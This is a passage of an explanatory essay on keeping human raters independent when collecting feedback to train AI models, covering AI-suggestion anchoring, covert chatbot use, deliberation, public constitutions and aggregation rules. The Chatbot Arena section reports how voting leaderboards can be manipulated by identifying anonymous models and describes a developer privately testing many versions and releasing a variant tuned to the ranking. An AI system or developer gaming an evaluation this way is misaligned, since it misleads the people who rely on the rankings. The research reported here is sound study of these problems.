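F1 combines the share of the model's labels that people also chose with the share of people's labels that the model found. The 0.79 comes from raters who saw the suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, so its apparent improvement came entirely from changes in the human labels. A developer who tests a model against labels like these is partly measuring the model's agreement with its own suggestions.

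With suggestions, raters felt they understood the task better but were no faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found them, so disclosure alone seems a weak protection.

The suggestions may still have been right. Twenty themes are a lot to keep in mind, and GPT-4 may have reminded people of some they had overlooked. But the labels from Llama 3.1, a model from another company, matched GPT-4's more closely than either model's labels matched those of unaided people, which suggests that both models applied the themes in a way that people did not. The difference could also change what a reader learned about New Yorkers. Unaided raters found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while raters who saw the text suggestions found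 19.

An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt Schroeder and colleagues' suggestion that experts might be harder to sway. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India, with and without a model's suggestions. Experts who had seen the suggestions agreed with 71% of the model's labels, compared with 44% for experts who worked unaided. They also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. Four people are too few to settle the matter, and it is hard to say how much of the time saved came from skipping work that needed doing.

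### Chatbots that raters use without saying so

Raters can also consult a chatbot in another window. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, so some of the others may have missed them. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to answer the survey.

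These are researchers' impressions, not a measured rate of use. Nearly two-thirds of the 44 cited an AI-like writing style, which people can misjudge, and the same proportion cited suspiciously fast work. Nine researchers had firmer evidence because their workers had volunteered that they used AI. The sample may also over-represent people who had met the problem and wanted to talk about it.

Of the 44 researchers who had seen workers use AI, 31 had taken precautions, most often by warning workers not to use it or by adding attention checks. Researchers whose precautions had worked would have seen no AI use and would not be among the 44, so this doesn't show that precautions fail. Of the ten who had expected AI use but taken no precautions, half hadn't known what to do.

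The survey covered only written answers, so its figures may not apply to comparisons. A rater choosing between two short jokes has little reason to use a chatbot, since pasting them in takes longer than reading them. The temptation is greater with two long answers about tax law, especially for a rater paid by the item. Chatbot use would also be harder to detect in comparisons, because the rater writes no text that could be examined for style. A very fast choice might reveal it, but raters can wait before submitting, which leaves the developer to rely on statistical checks of the finished labels.

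### Safeguards and what they cost

Most protections for independence are simple, but none is free.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private first answers | Cascades | Raters can't catch one another's slips before answering |
| No visible tallies | Anchoring on earlier scores | Raters get less feedback on their work |
| Random order of items and answers | Habits and tiredness that affect everyone at the same point | Software must track the order, and linked items are harder to keep together |
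| Limits on chat between raters | Copying and informal rules | Slower help with genuine problems, and lonelier work |
| Separate shifts or suppliers | One group's habits spreading to all | More contracts, training and supervision |
| Rules on AI assistance | Errors shared through a chatbot | Hard to enforce, and honest raters may face accusations |

Collecting first answers privately and hiding the tallies give the most benefit for the effort. Both are mostly a matter of software, and together they stop Ann and Ben from deciding for everyone else in the queue. The developer should also hide model names, because raters who know that one answer came from a famous model may all vote for it based on the model's reputation.

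Raters who click without reading can bias the results, not just add noise, if the answers always appear in the same positions. Suppose opinion is evenly divided between two answers, but a tenth of raters always click on the left. If answer A is always on the left, it gets 55% of the votes, and a reward model trained on those votes will score it slightly higher. If the software puts A on the left half the time, those clicks cancel out. The order of items should also be randomised, so that raters don't all judge the same item last, when they are tired.

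Limits on chat need more care, because a developer who closes it will lose raters' reports of broken items and their questions about instructions. A reasonable compromise is to let raters discuss the software and the instructions freely, but not items they haven't yet judged. Raters can ask the developer about a live item, and the developer should explain the question without hinting at an answer.

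Separate shifts and suppliers limit the damage when the other safeguards fail. If a hundred raters share one chat and all copy the first answer, the developer gets one independent judgment, whereas the same copying within ten groups that have no contact with each other would still leave ten. Splitting the work among suppliers also lets the developer see when a result depends on one of them. But this separation does little to keep judgments independent if the suppliers draw on the same online panel or their raters all use the same chatbot.

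Rules on raters' use of AI should depend on what the developer wants to learn. In a poll about the pensioner joke, any chatbot use spoils the answer, because the developer wants to know what the rater feels. When raters judge the dose of paracetamol, looking things up is part of doing the job well. The developer can ask them to answer from their own knowledge first, then let them look things up and have them record what they used. The developer will then at least know if half the pool consulted the same source.

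A ban on using AI is hard to enforce. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that telling workers not to use it may give some of them the idea. Blocking copy and paste makes AI harder to use, but doesn't stop people from retyping the text or photographing the screen. Penalties based on a hunch about writing style will fall on some innocent people and discourage others from admitting they used AI. Paying raters for enough time to read the answers probably helps more, because it gives them less reason to take a short cut.

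A single AI adviser may be the wrong way to help raters with difficult material. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies such as mirror life. Some heard from one AI, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Others read a debate in which two copies of the AI argued for opposite statements, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may be luck. Still, raters who read opposing arguments have to decide between them rather than simply agree with a single recommendation.

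### Training that explains and training that dictates

Like any source that all raters consult, shared training can make their judgments less independent, but they need some of it. Without a common understanding of the question, they will answer different questions and their disagreement will mean very little. The aim is to explain what the question means without suggesting an answer.

A simple test of rater training is whether someone who disagrees with the developer could complete it and still disagree. "Say whether the joke offends you, not whether it might offend someone else" passes, as does "Choose 'can't judge' if you don't understand the joke". "Jokes about memory loss are offensive" fails because it tells raters what to answer. That is fine if the developer wants raters to apply a style guide, but it defeats the purpose if the developer wants to find out what raters themselves think.

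Worked examples often influence raters' judgments without anyone intending it. If the training shows five jokes with their "correct" ratings, raters will look for the pattern and apply it. For a poll, the examples could instead show two raters who understood the question but gave opposite answers. For factual questions, examples can show correct answers as long as they don't reveal the answers to the items raters are about to judge.

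Feedback during the work can have the same effect. If a supervisor sends back every rating that looks odd, raters will soon learn what the supervisor likes. Developers can avoid this by correcting raters only on items with one defensible answer, such as Meta's attention checks.

Choi and colleagues offer a useful model of how raters can share definitions and still label independently. Their four experts first drew up lists of topics, then compared them, decided which topics were too broad, and agreed on 20 with written definitions. Each expert then labelled new interviews without talking to the others.

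Even so, a common source had already influenced the topics. Two of the experts had drawn up their lists with a model's suggestions in front of them, and they mostly merged or deleted those suggestions instead of adding topics of their own. Eight of the 20 final topics matched the model's exactly, though the experts might have chosen some of these anyway. A developer who wants independent labels should keep AI suggestions out of the definitions too, or at least have people write their own list before they see the AI's.

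### When exchange makes a crowd more accurate

The case for keeping raters apart is not complete, because several experiments have found that people judge better as a crowd after some contact.

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) put people into online groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone answered alone, then revised their answer twice. In 13 groups, everyone had the same number of connections, and each person saw the average estimate of four others. In another 13, one central person was connected to the other 39, who saw only that person's estimate. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

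Becker and colleagues measured errors in standard deviations of people's first estimates, so that different questions were comparable.

| Group | Error of the average, before | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally connected | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, whose estimate pulled towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, whose estimate pulled away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |
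| No exchange | 0.69 | 0.68 |

In the equally connected groups, estimates converged much as they had in Zürich, but the average became more accurate. According to Becker and colleagues, this happened because people who were further from the truth tended to change their estimates more, even when the gap between their own estimate and their neighbours' was the same.

To see why that helps, suppose a joke would offend 30% of adults and two raters guess 28% and 52%. Their average is 40%. If both move halfway towards it, they reach 34% and 46%, and the average is still 40%. But if the better guesser moves only a quarter of the way, to 31%, while the other still moves halfway, the average falls to 38.5%, which is closer to the truth. The crowd's estimate improves because the people who know more move less towards the average.

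This only works if no one has too much influence. In the groups with a central person, the outcome depended on whether that person happened to move the others toward the right answer. Choosing a reliable central person would have been difficult, because accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on another. A chatbot that every rater consults is in the same central position, and so is a supervisor whose views everyone knows.

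The improvement from equal exchange was modest, at about 11%. Lorenz's groups in Zürich that saw averages also improved slightly, so the two findings conflict less than they first appear to. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that the research looked contradictory because people expected communication always to help or always to harm. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on how concentrated the influence is and how the first estimates are distributed. A developer can control who has influence, but usually learns the distribution only after collecting private answers.

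Discussion may have more effect than exchanging numbers alone, because people can also exchange reasons. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested this on 5,180 people in an auditorium in Buenos Aires. Each person first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had a minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight alone again.

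For the main comparison, Navajas and colleagues used the 280 five-person groups with complete records, or 1,400 people. Each group talked about each question for at most a minute. The average of four groups' agreed answers, representing 20 people, had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers.

A second chance to think doesn't explain this, because answers to the four undiscussed questions improved by less than 3%. The groups weren't simply averaging either, because their agreed answers were more accurate than those produced by applying any of seven formulas to the members' first answers, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their decisions, though people are not always good judges of how they decided.

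Separation between the groups also mattered. Answers within each group moved closer together, but the groups moved further apart, so their errors were less alike. Taking each revised answer from a different group gave 26% less error than taking the same number of answers from fewer groups. People can therefore discuss a question in small groups without the whole crowd converging on the same answer.

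These were general-knowledge questions with checkable answers, and nobody had a reason to argue for a wrong one. Choosing between two chatbot answers is a different task. The closest evidence comes from Carro and colleagues. Some of their participants read an AI debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

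Perhaps the raters had little to tell one another, since everyone in a group had read the same arguments and none was an expert. Simple votes without discussion did about as well, at 62.5%, and votes weighted by confidence reached 65%. Carro and colleagues calculated these results from answers they had already collected, so they are not a separate test of voting against discussion. But they give no reason to pay for discussion when raters all have the same information.

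### Answer, discuss, answer again

A developer can keep the benefits of both approaches by collecting private answers before discussion starts. The Buenos Aires procedure can be adapted to rating work as follows.

1. Each rater answers alone, with a level of confidence and a sentence of explanation. The software locks the answer.
2. Raters join groups of about five that have no contact with one another. Nobody leads, and a moderator, if there is one, only keeps time and takes notes.
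3. The group discusses reasons. It may record that it did not agree.
4. Each rater answers again, alone.
5. The developer stores both answers, along with the group each rater was in.

Raters should record their confidence in the first step, before any discussion, because discussion can inflate it. Just seeing others' estimates inflated the confidence of the students in Zürich. Confidence recorded before discussion can indicate which judgments are more likely to be right. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate judged correctly 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

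Groups of raters should be free to disagree. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three AI judges to reach a unanimous verdict, a judge in the minority gave way 54% of the time, compared with 25% when the panel could stay divided. Accuracy also fell from 49% to 44%. People may give way less often than language models, but a forced verdict would still hide disagreement that the developer wants to find.

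On the paracetamol question, if only the pharmacist notices that the answer doesn't mention cold remedies, her four colleagues can outvote her in the first round. If she then explains the danger in a discussion, they can check the packet and change their minds. The group's second-round judgments are probably the better guide to which answer is safer.

If the developer is polling raters to learn how the joke strikes an ordinary reader, it should use their first answers and can skip the discussion. A rater who laughed when reading the joke alone but took offence after talking to four others is no longer reporting that reaction. If the raters are there to decide whether the model should tell such jokes, their second answers are the considered decision, and comparing them with the first answers shows how far the discussion moved the raters.

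The procedure takes a lot of rater time. Suppose a rater needs two minutes to judge an item alone and another five and a half to discuss it and answer again. Five private ratings on each of 1,000 items take 10,000 minutes. Navajas and colleagues found no advantage from only one or two groups, so a developer might want four groups, or twenty people, to discuss each item. Discussing just 50 of the 1,000 items this way would add 7,000 minutes.

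It makes sense to collect only private ratings for most items, and to reserve discussion for those where a mistake would be serious or the first answers are divided for no obvious reason. The developer should also include a few items on which everybody agreed, because a shared misconception produces agreement too, and a rater who doubted the right answer when alone may raise it in discussion.

When pooling the second answers, the developer should not count five people from one group as five independent raters. The developer can instead give each group a single vote or draw one member's answer from each group. The first answers still show how many people held each view before hearing from anyone else.

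Some items should have known answers, and some raters should answer twice without any discussion, as the control groups did in Becker's experiment. The developer can then see whether discussion improved accuracy more than answering a second time did. If discussion made the answers less accurate, the developer can still use the first ones.

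## Spreading control over prompts, criteria and recruitment

Raters can't copy one another if they first answer in private, but the developer can still influence all their answers by choosing the prompts, writing the rules and deciding who takes part. Surowiecki's idea of decentralisation concerns this kind of control. People close to a matter often know things that a central office doesn't, and a crowd is wiser when its members can use that knowledge.

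Suppose a developer in London writes a guideline saying that a good answer about paracetamol tells adults to take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. British shops sell 500 mg tablets, so eight make 4 grams. Indian pharmacies commonly sell 650 mg tablets, and eight of those make 5.2 grams. An Indian pharmacist would see the problem at once. But if her job is to check answers against the guideline, she will pass a dangerous answer, and the developer won't learn that the guideline is wrong for India.

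González Barman and colleagues give an example from the coronavirus pandemic. Social scientists and managers of retirement homes joined a public debate that doctors and epidemiologists had dominated. They helped to expose questionable assumptions in the modelling, and didn't need to know more about viruses than the epidemiologists to do so.

### Who decides what

Coyne sorts a developer's decisions into selecting raters, instructing them, checking their work and combining their answers. The list should also include choosing the prompts and responses they rate.

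| Decision | How it could skew a study of the pensioner joke |
|---|---|
| Who writes the prompts | Nobody judges the kinds of joke that the developer didn't think of |
| Who supplies the answers | Raters choose between two jokes when they would prefer none |
| Who writes the guidelines and criteria | Raters apply the author's idea of offence |
| Who recruits | The agency's usual workers stand in for the public |
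| Who removes raters | People with unusual views leave the pool as "unreliable" |

The guidelines can outweigh everything else. Suppose 30% of a pool of 1,000 raters would object to the joke without guidelines. The guideline's author dislikes jokes about age and tells raters to mark them as offensive. If 90% of raters follow the rule and the rest go by their own opinion, 930 will mark the joke as offensive. If the author had written that jokes about age are acceptable, only 30 of the same raters would have marked it as offensive. Either way, 900 of the 1,000 ratings follow the author's view rather than the rater's own.

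Screening for agreement at recruitment narrows the rater pool, and dropping raters who differ from the developer's own "gold" labels narrows it further. Coyne takes such labels as a sign that raters are there to extend the developer's judgment, and OpenAI has been open about using raters in this way. In its *LLM Specification*, a 2024 draft of what it now calls the Model Spec, the company said it intended the text as guidelines for the researchers and annotators who create RLHF data. This use of raters becomes a problem when a developer presents the resulting data as the public's opinion.

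### Participants who choose the topic

Prompts are the easiest thing to hand over to raters. In PRISM, participants held 8,011 live conversations with language models, largely on topics they chose themselves. Kirk and colleagues kept control of the models, the rating scales and the recruitment.

This freedom makes participants harder to compare, because few of them judge the same item. If one participant gives 40 points to an answer about inheriting land and another gives 80 to an answer about speed limits, the first may be a harsher judge or may have received a worse answer. A developer can address this by also asking everyone to judge a small set of shared prompts.

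### A public constitution

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model makes some of the comparisons that humans would otherwise make, following a list of principles called a constitution. Whoever writes the principles can therefore have as much influence as a whole pool of raters.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited the American public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 adults used Polis, an online tool for large group discussions, to vote on one another's statements. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any of their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast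 38,252 votes.

The researchers still made many of the decisions. They supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, because participants in the pilots had been confused without examples. Problems in the pilots also led them to exclude people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, even though the model might affect those people too.

The researchers then moderated the list down to 275 statements. Most of their criteria were uncontroversial, such as removing duplicates and insults. But they also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. That is a weaker reason, since participants were saying what an AI should do, and a later model with access to email could report a crime.

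To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used voting patterns to divide participants into two groups. They estimated how likely each group was to agree with a statement and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement with 80% support in both groups scores 0.64, while one with 99% in one group and 50% in the other scores about 0.50. The cut-off was 0.723, which requires about 85% support in each group if support is equal. The median statement fell just below it, at 0.70. The researchers set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, so Anthropic's own document determined how many ideas the public could contribute.

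About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness. The two models did about equally well in maths, general knowledge and helpfulness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Raters judged Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

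When the models answered questions from opinion polls, the public model's answers matched Americans' views slightly less well than the other model's did, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer polls as people do, so a developer who trained a model to imitate people's opinions would not have given them what they wanted.

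The public's principles shaped an experimental model, but Anthropic decided what to put into its products. According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic added one principle from this project, on respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI asks for reactions

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to react to answers instead of writing rules. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. Nobody had to read the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Participants needed to read English but could write their explanations in their native language.

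OpenAI chose the prompts. It also had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. This training may explain some of the agreement, and a different model might have disagreed with people more often.

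The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher or a reasoning model turned them into proposed changes, which went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the exercise, says OpenAI adopted a clarification that models may write political content for a broad audience about any party or politician. Many participants also wanted models to write more narrowly tailored political content, but OpenAI turned this down because of the risk of mass targeting. It deferred another popular proposal, to allow erotica for consenting adults, until it had done more work on safeguards.

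OpenAI's caution about political content is reasonable, because someone who judges a single campaign message can't see what would happen if a model wrote a million of them, each for a different voter. But the participants were only advising OpenAI. In Coyne's terms, they supplied evidence and had no authority.

OpenAI also admits that it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It probably could have, because 685 of them returned for a later study.

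### Who writes the criteria

The same exercise collected criteria for judging answers. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt, from −10 (something to avoid) to +10 (something to do), and could then add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

When people wrote their own criteria, the quality was very uneven. Some participants entered "+1" or "I like this", and one gave the model the contradictory instruction to "be neutral and take a position on one side". Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove such entries, which gave those models some influence over whose criteria counted.

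The design also gave the developer a less obvious form of control. Participants didn't see the criteria that others had written, so each of these was rated only by its author. To score answers, Hitzig and colleagues weighted each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A ready-made criterion with an average of 6 from sixteen people gets a weight of 12, while one that a participant wrote and rated 10, the maximum, gets a weight of 10. A moderately popular suggestion from the developer can therefore count for more than a participant's strongest preference. Showing some of the new criteria to later participants would have made the weighting fairer.

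Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list included a request for Islamic context to explain why people there accept the practice, and another to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short list included neither, though it kept a request for simple analogies. Shortening a list this way can easily remove a detail that someone with local knowledge might think essential.

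The loss didn't show up in the main results. In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 prompts, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, whether the researchers used the full list or the short one. Both lists also matched the crowd's overall ordering for about three-quarters of answer pairs. But these are averages over many people, so they would hardly change if the short list served a small group badly.

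### Volunteers and regional groups

Volunteer projects can give up control of recruitment as well. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes an open project in which more than 13,500 volunteers helped build a training dataset for chatbots. They wrote prompts, answered as the assistant and ranked one another's replies. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The organisers wrote the guidelines, built the website and removed spam.

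Anyone could join, but the contributors were not very varied. Of the 226 who answered a survey, 89% were men, and the median age was 26. Most messages were in English or Spanish. A project open to any volunteer tends to attract people who already like the subject and have free time, so its pool can be narrower than that of a company that uses quotas.

Regional organisers can help spread control over prompts, criteria and recruitment. Aya, a project led by the research lab of the AI company Cohere, had volunteer coordinators for particular languages. *Aya Dataset* (2024) reports contributions from 2,997 people in 119 countries, who produced about 204,000 prompts with answers in 65 languages. Fluent speakers can notice that a translated joke no longer works, or that a polite phrase sounds cold.

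Standards are then likely to differ between groups. If Yoruba speakers rate their answers at 4.5 out of 5 on average and Finnish speakers rate theirs at 3.5, the Yoruba answers may be better or the Finnish reviewers may be stricter. Having bilingual reviewers score some answers from both groups would help to tell these explanations apart. The developer shouldn't just adjust every group's scores to the same average, because that would also erase real differences in quality.

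### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at Berkeley launched in 2023, gives its raters even more control. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one by whatever standard they like. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). It turns the votes into a public ranking of models, which AI companies have used to advertise their products.

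Open voting is vulnerable to organised manipulation. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, even on a site that hides the models' names. The attacker could then vote for a favoured model whenever it appeared. In an offline simulation, about a thousand such votes were enough to change the ranking. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences, but some of these, such as requiring users to log in, also discourage honest visitors.

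The more serious dispute is about how the platform treats the companies whose models compete. Visitors choose the prompts and cast the votes, but the platform decides which models appear, how often, and who receives the data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argues that these decisions favoured a few large companies, letting them test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta, for example, tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

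Private testing can raise a score by luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will, on average, appear about 20 points better than it is.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received 29.7%. The comparison is a little unfair, because it compares companies that have many models with individual models. Still, companies can use the data to learn what voters like. When Singh and colleagues added Arena data to a small model's training, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts more than doubled, although a language model judged that test, not the site's visitors. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

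LMArena, which ran the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said it published scores only for the models that companies released, not the best score from private testing. It also denied that it was unfair for one company to submit more versions than another, since all companies were welcome to submit more.

The first point is a good answer to the problem of luck, provided that new votes determine the published score. But a company that tests 27 versions still learns which style voters prefer, and can release a model that suits them especially well. LMArena's policy had also failed in at least one case. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place, but it had been tuned for human preference and differed from the version people could download. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

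### What to keep central

In almost any project, the developer should keep control of payment and data format. Raters shouldn't depend for their wages on a local organiser whose views they might contradict, and datasets are hard to combine when groups record their answers differently.

The developer should also set the safety limits, because it is responsible for the harm its model does. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override, and the public can reasonably have more say over the defaults. But a developer could call almost any unwelcome result a safety problem, so it should publish its limits before it collects answers and explain any later exception.

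The other decisions depend on what the answers are for.

| Purpose | The developer decides | Raters or local groups decide |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the developer's rules | Prompts, guidelines, recruitment and checks | Which cases to report because the rules don't fit |
| Check facts | The question and the qualifications needed | Which flaws to look for, including those on no checklist |
| Poll the public | The sample and the exact question | Their own reaction; local groups also test the translation |
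| Decide how the model should behave | Safety limits, announced in advance | The agenda, the principles and the final wording |
| Learn what people ask | Privacy rules and a small shared set of prompts | All the other prompts |

A poll needs central control of recruitment, because volunteers don't represent the public. When raters have authority over the model's behaviour, an outside body should choose them, so that the developer can't pick people who will agree with it. Coyne compares such arrangements to independent agencies, which governments create but don't directly control. For the pensioner joke, a developer could commission a random group of adults, let them add their own examples and principles, and ask them to approve the final wording.

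Handing over decisions takes time, and local groups will sometimes write poor rules. A developer can start by keeping its central guideline and letting each group propose exceptions, with a reason and an example. It should publish the proposals it rejects as well as those it accepts. Even a text box for local problems with the guideline would have let the Indian pharmacist report the 650 mg tablets.

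## Choosing the aggregation rule

The developer's choice of aggregation rule determines how much the Indian pharmacist's report of the 650 mg tablets counts against the answers of raters who missed the problem. The best rule for a question with a right answer is the one that produces that answer most often. When raters want different things, the rule helps determine whose wishes the model follows.

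### Majority, mean and median

The simplest rules are a majority vote for yes-or-no questions and a mean or median for numbers. Suppose five raters estimate the most paracetamol an adult can take in a day, in grams, and answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 40, because the last rater misplaced a decimal point. The mean is 11 grams and the median is 4. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers because it doesn't depend on how far they are from the rest. But when everyone is careful and the errors follow a bell curve, the median is less precise than the mean, and it takes about 157 independent answers to match the precision of a mean of 100. None of these rules helps if most raters err in the same direction.

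A majority vote also ignores how sure people are. Suppose three raters each think there is a 30% chance that a stated dose is right, and a pharmacist puts it at 99%. The vote goes 3–1 against the dose. The mean probability, 47%, is also against it, but only just. Multiplying the raters' odds, three of 3 to 7 and one of 99 to 1, gives about 7.8 to 1 in favour, or 89%. This assumes the raters have separate evidence. If they all have the same evidence, it is safer to average the odds by taking the fourth root of the product, which gives 63%.

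Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, compared such rules on 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. Each of 376 people judged every claim by clicking on a probability scale. These are the results with plenty of ratings per claim:

| Rule | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One rater picked at random | 62% |
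| Majority vote | about 70% |
| Mean probability | 75% |
| Averaged odds | 77% |
| Averaged odds, after correcting each rater's habits using known answers | 82% |
| A model of each rater's habits, with no known answers | 83% |

Learning how each person used the scale improved the results, but correcting everyone's overconfidence by the same amount didn't. Multiplying the raters' odds gave conclusions that were far too confident, and averaging them gave conclusions that were too cautious, which suggests that the raters' evidence partly overlapped.

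### Working out who is reliable

The last row of the table involves a circular problem, because a developer needs the right answers to measure how reliable each rater is, and knowing the raters' reliability helps to find the right answers. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, handles this by alternately estimating the answers and the raters' reliability, using each estimate to update the other.

1. Give each item a provisional label, such as the majority's answer.
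2. Compare each rater's answers with those labels to estimate how often the rater errs.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to raters who seem to err less.
4. Repeat steps two and three until the labels stop changing.

For a question such as "Is this dose right?", step three uses Bayes's theorem:

odds that the dose is right = prior odds × the product, over all raters, of P(rater's answer if right) / P(rater's answer if wrong)

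The full method estimates separate error rates for right and wrong doses, since some raters approve nearly everything. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each rater is equally accurate on both, and the two are equally common. Two careful raters are correct 90% of the time and three careless ones 60% of the time. A majority vote of the five is correct 88% of the time.

In the first round, the careful raters agree with the majority on 85.6% of items and the careless ones on 68.1%. The majority also makes mistakes, so these figures are only rough estimates of the raters' accuracy, but they rank the raters correctly. If the two careful raters approve a dose and the three careless ones reject it, the odds in its favour are (85.6/14.4)² × (31.9/68.1)³, or about 3.6 to 1, so the method overturns the 3–2 vote. Further rounds move the estimates towards the true 90% and 60%, which give odds of 24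 to 1 for that dose. With enough items, about 93% of the final labels are correct.

All this assumes that raters err independently. Suppose the three careless raters copy a chatbot that is right 70% of the time. They outvote the other two on every item, so the provisional labels are the chatbot's answers. Step two then estimates that the copiers never err, while the careful raters look careless because they match the chatbot on only 66% of items. Later rounds can't correct this, just as reweighting did little to help Kohli's panels of AI judges.

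The method also needs many answers from each rater. When each person has rated only one claim, Stinson and colleagues suggest predicting whether a claim is true from the distribution of its ratings, including their average, spread and skew. This approach reached about 83% accuracy with 75 ratings per claim, but only after training on 100 or more claims with known answers.

### The surprisingly popular answer

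If most raters share a misconception, all these rules will usually adopt it. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find a knowledgeable minority. Each rater answers the question and also predicts how other people will answer it. The rule then picks the answer that beats its predictions by the most:

lead of an answer = actual share choosing it − average predicted share

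Suppose a hundred raters judge whether someone who has taken the full daily dose of paracetamol can safely add a cold remedy that contains it. Seventy say yes and expect 80% of people to agree with them. Thirty know it is unsafe and say no, but expect 70% of people to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 77%, but only 70% say it. "No" gets 30%, more than the predicted 23%, so the rule picks "no".

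This works because people who know something unusual usually know the common view as well, but people who hold the common view don't have the unusual information. The raters don't need fully separate evidence, since whatever they all know affects both their answers and their predictions and largely cancels out. But they have to answer in private. If they can see a running tally, they will predict the tally, and the difference between the predicted and actual answers will disappear.

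The rule can also favour a small, misinformed minority. If 5% of raters believe that herbal tea makes a double dose safe, and raters predict on average that 3% will say so, the false answer is the surprisingly popular one. The rule requires the developer to pay for a second question on every item.

### When raters want different things

Weighting raters by reliability can make labels more accurate, but it becomes risky when raters disagree about values. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied a relative of Dawid–Skene to comparisons, weighting raters by how their choices vary together across items. In simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters comparing the movements of virtual robots, most raters made mistakes 15% to 40% of the time. The weighted labels were usually more accurate than a majority vote when some raters were much more reliable than others.

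The method assumes that most of the crowd has the same goal. It can pick out a group that consistently disagrees with the majority, but that group might be careless, be hostile or have a different goal. If a developer used it to choose jokes, people with an unusual sense of humour would look like bad raters.

Now suppose that no rater is mistaken. A developer is choosing between jokes X and Y, which raters enjoy as follows on a scale from 0 to 1.

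| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% of raters | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.94 |

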